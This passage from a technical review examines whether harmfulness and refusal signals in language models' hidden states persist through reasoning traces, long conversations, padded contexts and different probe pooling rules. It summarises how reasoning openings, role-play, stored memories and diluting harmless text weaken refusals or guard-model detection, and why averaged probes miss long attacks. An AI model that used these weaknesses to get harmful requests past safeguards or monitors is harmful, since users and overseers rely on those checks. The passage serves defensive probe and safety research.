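Small differences in the wording of the opening could determine whether the model complied. For the identity theft prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning opened with the question of how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it began "someone is asking me". The same two openings produced scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the same larger model. Both openings describe the same harmful request, so a large change in refusal need not involve any change in how well the model represents the harm.

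### How an early forecast can coexist with a causal trace

An AUROC measures how well a probe ranks different cases, so it can be high even if the probe ignores the trace, because most of the differences in outcome may lie between prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 30 out of 100 prompts, always answers another 30, and refuses the remaining 40 half the time, depending on the trace it writes. With 50 refusals and 50 compliant answers, there are 2,500 pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer to rank. A probe that scores each prompt only by its probability of refusal ranks 2,100 pairs correctly and ties on 400. Its AUROC is $(2100 + 200)/2500 = 0.92$, even though the trace decides the outcome for 40% of the prompts.

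The early hidden state can also influence refusal by shaping the reasoning trace. A model inclined to refuse is more likely to write a cautious opening, which in turn makes refusal more likely. A probe at the first token can predict the result because the opening usually follows from the model's initial state. Replacing the opening can still change the result, because later tokens depend on the words in the trace. The first hidden state cannot contain the outcome of random word choices the model has not yet made.

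Both studies include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS, so a difference in models does not explain the difference in their findings, which is also smaller than it first seems. Ri and colleagues found that between 71% and 92% of changes of stance in the text, depending on the model, had no measurable effect on the answer. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. An outcome that forms in the first sentences, as in the DeepSeek model, would also look nearly fixed by the time 20% of the trace was complete.

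The experiments that fix or resample a trace measure only the model's answers, so they cannot show whether a representation of harmfulness persists. They do give reason to expect that a probe trained to forecast refusal at the first token will become outdated on some prompts, even if the representation of harm does not change.

### Drops in the refusal signal

In models that comply with many harmful requests, researchers have found refusal signals that drop at the start or end of the reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three DeepSeek distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They projected hidden states onto refusal vectors taken from the chat models and averaged the projections over layers. On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' scores stayed fairly close to the chat models' scores until the end of the prompt,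 then fell sharply below them at the first generated token.

However, a chat model typically opens a refusal with "I", whereas most of the reasoning models' traces began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. Some of the gap may therefore reflect these different opening words. A low average projection at the first token is also compatible with an accurate forecast there, because the remaining differences between traces can still predict which ones will end in refusal. The opening does affect behaviour, since forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", reduced harmful answers on one test set from 37.4% to 4.5%.

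Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that some models' refusal scores drop at the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a linear probe on last-layer hidden states at the final token of the marker that closes the reasoning, then applied it unchanged to positions from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including the DeepSeek distilled ones, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and in some cases the score rose.

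This collapse and the jump found by Weng and colleagues occur at almost the same place, at the end of the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. Differences in the models tested explain much of the apparent conflict, because the jump appeared in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and Qwen3-Thinking was among the models without a collapse. The measures also differ, since the probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* can detect a disposition to refuse in the middle of a sentence, while the writing score detects only a preference among possible next words. The same reasoning trace could therefore produce a high plateau on the probe and a low writing score.

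The plateau may reflect harmful subject matter rather than refusal. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so the labels do not separate harmfulness from refusal. The probe may respond mainly to harmful subject matter during the reasoning, then mainly to whether the model is about to refuse at the closing tokens, just before the answer begins. The score would then fall before a harmful answer even if the hidden states still represented the harm well. Testing the probe at both positions on refused harmless requests and accepted harmful ones would show whether this happened.

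Yin and colleagues traced the drop in refusal score at the closing tokens to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, from a baseline of just over 30% for the two DeepSeek models on one of the tests. The method scales down a head's output throughout the text, so the improvement could also come from changes earlier in the reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the refusal score dropped less and the models refused more often.

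*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal component of the hidden states shrinks as unrelated reasoning grows longer. That result concerns refusal, not harmfulness, so the model might still represent the request as harmful while the refusal signal weakens.

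## Long conversations and long harmless contexts

A reasoning trace mostly stays on one request, but a long conversation can change the topic, the assistant's role and the rules for answering. A long document can surround a request with harmless text. Either kind of context can change a probe's score or the model's behaviour without removing any information about the request.

### Yes/no questions and the margin score

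Lampinen and colleagues followed a direction for factual truth through a conversation, which required statements whose truth they knew at every point. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they removed ambiguous cases by hand. "Yes" is therefore correct about as often as "no", so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

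At each point in a conversation, the researchers appended a question with each of its two answers in turn and took the hidden state at the token "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and held back the rest for testing.

If $\phi(q,a)$ is the regression's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, the margin over a set of questions $Q$ is

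$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false ones do. Since $\phi = w^\top h + b$, it equals

$$w^\top \sum_{i} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

The offset $b$ cancels, so a conversation that shifts every score by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. A constant difference between "Yes" and "No" tokens also cancels, because the questions are balanced. But the margin is a sum of raw scores, so, like a projection, it can shrink while the two groups remain just as easy to tell apart.

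### Opposite day

In the first of the simplest test's three exchanges, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The other two exchanges were examples of wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Before the conversation, the factuality direction, fitted without any conversation, cleanly separated true from false answers to the held-out questions. The separation was much weaker after the first exchange and had reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way to yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

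Perhaps neither direction represented truth or ethics. The true answer is normally also the one the model is supposed to give, so a regression can't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a stricter factuality direction. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data but still labeled answers by whether they were true, so that the direction would not depend on which answer the prompt called for. Similarly, testing a harmfulness direction on harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused helps separate harmfulness from refusal.

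The stricter direction still reversed in two longer conversations, which the researchers replayed to Gemma. One was a published exchange about a model's own consciousness. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each, the margin for questions on the topic was negative, while generic questions roughly kept theirs. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar pattern:

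| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The answers changed along with the scores, so even the stricter direction may partly track the answer that fits the conversation. Its training data separated truth from the expected answer in one way, and the role-plays did so in another. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as factuality could be read reliably, and remained through the later layers, so the choice of layer does not explain it.

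### Roles, stories and model size

When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, the scores reversed in much the same way, so replaying someone else's conversation did not cause the reversal. This is some reassurance about other experiments with replayed text, though it comes from a single conversation.

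Unusual subject matter was not enough to cause it either. The margin changed much less when the assistant wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious had slightly more. But in a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores for questions about consciousness swung depending on which side was speaking.

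One further exchange after the chakras conversation moved the scores for chakra questions substantially back towards the truth, though they did not fully recover. In that exchange, the user said that the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its responses, and the scripted reply criticised those responses. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-playing. The results are hard to explain as a loss of information, because one more exchange could not easily restore a difference between true and false answers that the conversation had erased.

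The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version, perhaps because the smallest model uses its context less. In Qwen3 14B, from another family, the factuality and ethics directions both reversed on opposite day, though with more noise. The researchers could not run the longer tests on Qwen because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation. All the evidence of reversal in longer conversations therefore comes from Gemma.

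The steering test used a separate direction, fitted at the token before the answer. Adding this direction in an empty context made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely on chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as in the empty context. Because the factuality direction was fitted at a different token, the test does not show that the reversed factuality scores caused the wrong answers.

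### What carries over to harmfulness

A score that reverses sign can appear to have decayed. If the gap between harmful and harmless cases goes from 4 to −4 over a conversation, it passes through zero, and researchers who stopped measuring there would report that the signal had vanished. Averaging across conversations can also hide the signal. If the gap is 4 in half of the conversations and −4 in the other half, the average is zero even though the direction separates harmful from harmless cases in every conversation.

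It is less clear that a harmfulness direction would reverse. Lampinen and colleagues measured how the model represents a new question and answer at the end of a conversation, not how well it retains a request from the beginning. Playing a role that calls for false answers can also lead a model to swap its representations of true and false, but few conversations would lead it to do the same for harmful and harmless requests.

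The ethics test comes closest to testing harmfulness, but it covers only opposite day. Its direction came from questions in an empty context, so it may have represented the expected answer rather than anything about ethics. None of these conversations was used to test a direction for harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tracked such a direction for up to ten turns in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate, but this may be partly because later turns stated the harm more explicitly.

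### Personal memories

Context can also move harmful requests towards harmless ones without any role-play. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, studied assistants that store facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. The memories were ordinary facts about hobbies, work and plans. With a memory system called A-Mem, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 22.23% of a set of harmful queries, up from 8.63% without memories. The system retrieved only three memories at a time, so a long context cannot explain the increase.

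The researchers compared the model's hidden states for these queries with those for two reference collections, one of harmful instructions and one of ordinary ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and the first component separated the two collections. Without memories, the harmful queries lay near the harmful collection, but adding memories shifted them towards the ordinary one.

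Guo and colleagues do not report the size of this shift, and their comparison leaves out harmless queries with memories attached. Notes about someone's hobbies resemble everyday text, so adding them might move any query in the same direction. If harmless queries moved just as far, the gap between harmful and harmless queries would stay the same, and only a fixed threshold for separating them would fail. Some evidence suggests that the content of the memories matters, at least for behaviour. In GPT-4o, extra conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, increased harmful answers mainly to requests on related subjects.

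The shift could also be a revised judgement. A question about starting fires is more likely to be about a campfire if the user often goes hiking, and a representation of intent should respond to such evidence. The model may have given the hiking too much weight, but that would mean it misinterpreted the request, not that it failed to retain it.

### Refusals with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer contexts. They gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required simulated tools, such as web search or posting on social media, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. The table shows the results with random tokens placed after the task.

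| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks without padding | Refusals with long padding | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | About 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | 10% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10–20% in most categories | Fairly stable, with a jump near its 128,000-token limit | Fell by 10 points |
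| GPT-5 | Very high | Still very high at 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The range for Grok reflects an inconsistency in the paper, which reports a rate of about 10% in its abstract but 40%, half the original 80%, in its results.

Under the same padding, Grok refused less often and GPT-4.1-nano refused more often. A general loss of ability is a more plausible explanation for much of this change than a harmfulness representation that faded in one model and grew stronger in the other. At 200,000 tokens, Grok could no longer complete harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate does not mean that it was carrying out the harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals in other models. They also used the models through commercial interfaces, which gave no access to hidden states and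 may have added their own safety filters.

In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the model began to act. Some refusals came only after the model had used a tool, which shows that information about harm can still affect behaviour after the model has begun the task.

Long contexts do not always weaken refusals this much. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 harmful requests word for word inside contexts of different lengths, as a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. The average share of safe responses across 15 models was 100% with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. Fu and colleagues used a neutral final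 question instead of a task with tools, which may explain part of the difference from the agents.

Distance can weaken the effect of a safety instruction as well as that of a request. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, gave Qwen3.5-4B a system prompt about safety, followed by text from old books and then a disguised harmful request. The system prompt helped less as the book text grew longer, and eventually the model did worse with it than with the same book text and no system prompt. Steering along a refusal direction at every token worked at all the lengths they tested, so the later layers could still turn a refusal signal into a refusal. But the researchers supplied that signal, so the test does not show whether the model's own signal remained.

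### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave models numbered lists of harmful and harmless sentences from social media and online comments. Each list was 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and the model had to give the numbers of the harmful sentences. For comparison, they also presented the sentences one at a time. The table gives each model's recall (the percentage of harmful sentences it found) and the percentage of all sentences it flagged in that easier test.

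| Collection and measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, recall | 89.1 | 70.5 | 90.0 |
| Hate speech, flagged (true share 38.1) | 71.1 | 45.9 | 70.2 |
| Offensive language, recall | 89.4 | 77.3 | 84.5 |
| Offensive language, flagged (true share 33.2) | 68.6 | 46.9 | 59.0 |
| Toxic comments, recall | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| Toxic comments, flagged (true share 10.8) | 37.5 | 21.6 | 37.0 |

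With long lists, Llama's recall fell as the input grew, and also when the researchers added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. Yet the share of sentences it flagged was now close to the true share of harmful sentences. Qwen and Mistral showed the same patterns. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last, and it recognised explicit abuse better than implied abuse.

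Some of the lost recall may only reflect stricter flagging. When Llama judged sentences one at a time, it caught 89% of the hate speech, but its figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences. If its scores for hateful and harmless sentences were normally distributed with the same spread, these rates would put the two averages 0.98 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.76. Raising the threshold until it flagged 38% of all sentences, the true share of hate speech, would then lower recall to about 61% without changing how well the model ranked the sentences.

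Recall also fell with length when the share of harmful sentences stayed the same, so stricter flagging does not fully explain the drop. Ghorbanpour and Fraser conclude that the models were better at estimating how much harmful content a list contained than at identifying which sentences were harmful. The task may contribute to this gap, since a model must keep track of up to 200 numbered sentences and write out the right numbers. It could represent a sentence as harmful and still omit its number from the answer.

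### How a decision can fail while the information remains

Padding added after a request does not change the hidden states at the request's tokens, because tokens cannot attend to later text. It can affect only the hidden states at later tokens, where the model may retrieve less information from the request or combine it with more material from elsewhere.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this kind of failure in guard models, which are safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. The researchers surrounded short unsafe passages with harmless encyclopedia text. Averaged over 15 guard models and settings, the share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at about 32,000 words. When they reached the same length by repeating the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length itself.

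In six of the models, Chen and colleagues then examined the token from which the model makes its decision. As the harmless text grew, the share of this token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the model's preference for "unsafe" over "safe" also weakened. Restricting the visible text to the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, averaged over all lengths. Restricting it to an equal amount of random filler lowered detection to 24.0%, so shortening the text does not by itself explain the improvement.

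The researchers also multiplied the attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured it. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads had almost no effect. The gain was small, so the decision token's low attention to the passage in these heads accounts for only part of the failure.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of header probes, the harmful answers were harmful throughout, much like the repeated passages, where detection held up fairly well. A harmful request followed by a long harmless answer is closer to the diluted case, so a header probe might do much worse there, even though the request's own hidden states would not have changed. Dilution may also be part of why harmfulness scores dip during reasoning traces and why some probes fail on long inputs.

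### Drift that levels off

Changes do not necessarily keep accumulating over a conversation. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of three models (two Llama and one Qwen) and those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of the same conversation. In one task, the models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user made increasingly conflicting demands. In another, they played customers with a set goal, such as exchanging an order. Over about eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a level that differed by model instead of growing steadily.

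To estimate that level, the researchers fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t,$$

which gives no average change at $D^* = -a/b$. In the rewriting task, $D^*$ was 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.8 for the 70B version. They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the conversation back towards this level. But random variation around a constant would produce one too. If each $D_t$ is $D^*$ plus independent noise, the expected change from one turn to the next is $D^* - D_t$, so $b$ is −1. The fitted value for the 70B model was −1.05, which is about what noise alone would give.

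Reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence of all three models in the customer conversations, by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimate of $D^*$ for the 8B model to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model to 15.7. The 8B estimate is doubtful, because the fitted $b$ was −2.44. The equation can also be written as

$$D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t,$$

and with that value of $b$ each deviation from $D^*$ would be 1.44 times as large as the one before. Such a process would swing ever further from its supposed resting point. Each fit used only the seven changes between eight turns, so the observed plateau is better evidence than the fitted equation.

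Dongre and colleagues did not study harmful requests or hidden states, and the plateau they found over ten turns might not last for a hundred. Still, their result shows why a study of persistence needs readings at many points in the generation. Suppose a harmfulness projection falls from 4 to 2 over the first 100 tokens and then stays at 2. A straight line through the readings at tokens 0 and 100 would reach zero at token 200, and only later readings could show that the decline had stopped.

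## Token position and pooling in harmfulness probes

A harmfulness score also depends on which token the probe is applied to, or on how the probe combines many tokens into one number. In one test on very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of harmful requests. A probe trained the same way but using the highest value of a moving average missed less than 2%. A researcher who tried only the average might have concluded that the signal had disappeared.

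### Six ways to fit a harm direction

Llorente-Saguer compared fitting methods and readout positions in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, in which others had removed the refusal direction. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless requests from five sources, three of which were not used for fitting.

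The simplest of the six methods is the difference between the two group averages. A second method starts from that direction and adjusts it to rank more pairs correctly, by maximising

$$\hat U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j} \sigma\!\left(w^\top (x_i - x_j)\right),$$

where $x_i$ runs over the harmful examples and $x_j$ over the harmless ones. Each term is close to 1 when the harmful example scores well above the harmless one, so the sum is a smooth substitute for AUROC. A third method applies the same optimisation to the angle between a hidden state and the direction, which ignores the hidden state's length. The other three use no harmful examples. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

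| Method | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimised projection | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Optimised angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Main axis of variation among harmless requests | 0.665 | 1.1% |
| Angle from the average harmless request | 0.607 | 0.3% |
| Random direction | 0.641 | 3.2% |

A random direction scores above 0.5 partly because the study replaces any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. This is reasonable for an unsupervised method, which has no labels to show which end of its axis is harmful. It would be a mistake in a study of persistence, because it would hide a reversal like the one Lampinen and colleagues found in role-playing conversations.

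Projections can also show an apparent loss of signal where angles do not. In the Qwen2.5 models, both projection methods fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while the optimised angle stayed above 0.95.

### Two readings of one prompt

Llorente-Saguer's four extraction protocols combine two choices. The prompt is either raw text or text in the model's chat format, and the reading comes either from the last token or from maximum pooling over all tokens. Here, maximum pooling applies to the hidden states and not to a probe's scores. For each coordinate $d$ of the vector, it keeps the largest value that any token has:

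$$f(p)_d = \max_t h_{t,d}.$$

The main results use maximum pooling on raw text, because base models have no chat format. In the four chat models, this method detected 81.3% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe on the last token of the raw text detected 69.3%, and one on the last token of the chat-formatted prompt detected 90.8%. The chat-formatted prompt ends with the assistant header, which also gave the best readings when Zhang and colleagues inserted it partway through an answer.

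Maximum pooling and last-token reading, applied to the same chat-formatted prompts at the same layer, produced directions that were 73 degrees apart on average, with a range of 63 to 78 degrees across the four chat models. Llorente-Saguer describes the directions as nearly perpendicular, but they still overlap. The cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, while two random directions in a space of about 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

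The last-token direction is built in the same way as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. To test whether detection depends on it, Llorente-Saguer removed it from every vector,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w,$$

where $w$ has length 1, and then fitted a new direction to what was left. With maximum pooling, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02. With last-token reading, it fell from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.80. (For the Llama model, the study reports 0.60 in one place and 0.81 in another for what appears to be the same test.) A detector that pools over the prompt can therefore do without the refusal direction, but one that reads only the last token depends heavily on it.

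Detection also still worked in the abliterated models. The study's summary reports an AUROC change within 0.003, but its results for individual models show drops of up to 0.007. The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 83.4% to 71.8% in Qwen2.5 and rose from 85.7% to 89.4% in Llama, with wide margins of error in both cases.

Pooling alone can rotate a direction, so the 73-degree angle does not show that the model represents harm differently at different tokens. Suppose that every token of a harmless prompt has the hidden state $(0, 0)$, and that a harmful prompt is identical except for its last token, which has $(1, -1)$. Last-token reading gives the direction $(1, -1)$. Maximum pooling gives $(1, 0)$, because the zeros at the other tokens are larger than $-1$. These directions are 45 degrees apart, although both come from the same change at the same token. No token has the pooled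 vector as its hidden state. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two protocols capture one feature in different ways or identify separate features.

### A frozen probe after a 73-degree turn

Suppose the harmfulness direction turned by the same 73° during a long answer while the probe stayed frozen. The 73° is only an assumption here, because Llorente-Saguer's angle is between two readings of a prompt, not two depths in an answer. If the harmful and harmless averages are 3 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions, the gap along the probe's direction would fall to $3\cos 73^\circ$, or about 0.88 standard deviations.

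| | Before the turn | Frozen probe after the turn | Refitted probe after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Caught at 1% false alarms | 75% | 7% | 75% |

As in the earlier example of a 60-degree turn, the refitted probe loses nothing, but the frozen probe's results would look like severe decay.

Probes transferred much better on real hidden states than in the illustration. When Llorente-Saguer scored each protocol's vectors with the other protocol's direction, the AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.99, so the assumption of equal noise must be wrong. The last-token direction averaged 0.94 on the pooled vectors. For the illustration to give that value, the noise along the old direction would have to be only 40% as large as the noise along the new one. The angle between two directions is little help in predicting how well a frozen probe will transfer unless the noise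 along each is also known.

The same study measured transfer between harm directions that differ because of training instead of token position. In Gemma-3, the chat model's harm direction lies 73 degrees from the base model's. When Llorente-Saguer applied the base model's direction to the chat model, the AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's own direction. The detection rate at 1% false alarms fell much further, from 75.1% to 17.5%, so AUROC alone would understate the loss.

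A frozen probe can score slightly lower at later token positions even when refitted probes show that the information has become easier to read. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes directions for whether a proposed answer is correct, read at three points in a prompt. Directions fitted separately at each point had AUROCs of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, 0.812 after a question about whether it was correct, and 0.818 where the model was about to respond. The direction fitted at the first point scored 0.703 and 0.730 when applied unchanged at the second and third.

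### Harmful requests inside other text

Probes at the last token of the prompt work well on plain requests but miss many of the same requests when other text surrounds them. *Before the Last Token* tests probes that compress the last token's hidden state to 64 numbers and use them to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. When the same requests were embedded in other text, the detection rate dropped to 72.2% in Llama, 86.9% in Mistral and 63.6% in OLMo. Lowering the threshold would not be a good remedy, because the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest.

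The compression to 64 numbers was not the main cause. With 1,024 numbers, detection of embedded requests rose to 78.0% in Llama, but it hardly changed in Mistral and fell to 55.7% in OLMo.

The probes missed 696 embedded requests. Software could locate the original wording of 279 of these, and in those the probes flagged the request's own tokens. But harmless prompts also contain high-scoring tokens, so taking the maximum score over each prompt flagged every harmless XSTest question as well as every embedded request. In Llama, the harmless questions' maximum scores averaged 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their last-token scores averaged 0.229.

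These probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may mean little. A frozen probe applied at a position it wasn't trained on can produce false positives as easily as it can miss a signal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem with other concepts. Performance was worse in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, when directions fitted at the last token were used to score every token and the highest score was taken.

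As an alternative, *Before the Last Token* presents a model of the whole sequence of hidden states. It first reduces each token's hidden state to the 64 directions along which the training data vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, two in this case, each with its own typical range of values. The score compares how well the two models fit the sequence $z$ of the $T$ tokens in the user's text:

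$$s = \frac{\log P_1(z) - \log P_0(z)}{T},$$

where $P_1$ is the likelihood under the model of harmful prompts and $P_0$ the likelihood under the model of harmless ones. The threshold comes from the plain training prompts alone.

| Model | Embedded requests caught, last token | Embedded requests caught, sequence model | XSTest flagged, last token | XSTest flagged, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
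| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught 652 of the 696 requests that the last-token probes had missed. Those requests were embedded in other text, but the harmless test questions had no similar text around them. The model could therefore have learned to treat the surrounding text as a sign of harm. Only a test on harmless requests embedded in the same way would show whether it had.

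It is also unclear how much token order matters. The last-token probe's 64 dimensions contained only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the average difference between missed requests and harmless prompts, while the sequence model's 64 dimensions contained 11.5% to 33.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better dimensions and from reading more tokens, and a model that ignored their order might do almost as well. The score is an average over tokens, so a long harmless document around the request could dilute it.

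### Why averages fail on long inputs

Google DeepMind encountered this dilution when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most training prompts were short, and the short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they placed harmful or ordinary coding requests before, after or within large amounts of code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

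The simplest probe averages its token scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

If a harmful request takes up 100 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens, it gets about 0.01% of the weight in the average probe score. If its tokens score 5 and all the others score −5, the average is −4.999, almost the same as the −5 for a prompt without a harmful request.

An attention probe gives each token a learned weight instead. With one head, its score is

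$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is the token's hidden state after a small neural network has processed it, $q$ determines the token's weight, and $v$ determines its score. The exponential, or softmax, weighting favours relevant tokens, but the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose that $q^\top y_j$ is 4 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, so that each has about 55 times the weight of an ordinary token. With 100 harmful and 100 ordinary tokens, the harmful ones receive 98% of the total weight. With 100 harmful tokens among 900,000, they receive only 0.6%.

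MultiMax, a design from Kramár and colleagues, avoids this by taking only the highest-scoring token for each of its heads and adding up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j.$$

Further harmless tokens cannot lower this score, but they can raise it, because each one is another chance for an unusually high value. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

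Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for further tests, a probe that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest one. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a request of ordinary length can still fill a whole window. Only the probe in the sixth row of the table had long prompts in its training data.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
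|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| Ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |

The first and third rows are the most informative comparison for the question of persistence. Both use linear probes trained with simple averaging, and only the pooling rule at test time differs. The moving average is

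$$e_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,e_{j-1},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, so it depends almost entirely on the last few tokens. Switching to its maximum reduced the miss rate from 99.13% to 1.73%. The harmful requests still produced high scores at their own tokens, and the average had hidden them. The cost was a large rise in false alarms, from 0.5% to 13.55%.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks. These results contradict a passage in their paper that says softmax weighting triggers too often on long inputs. Dilution explains the results much better. The thresholds may also have contributed to the misses, because the researchers set them on short prompts and penalised false alarms heavily.

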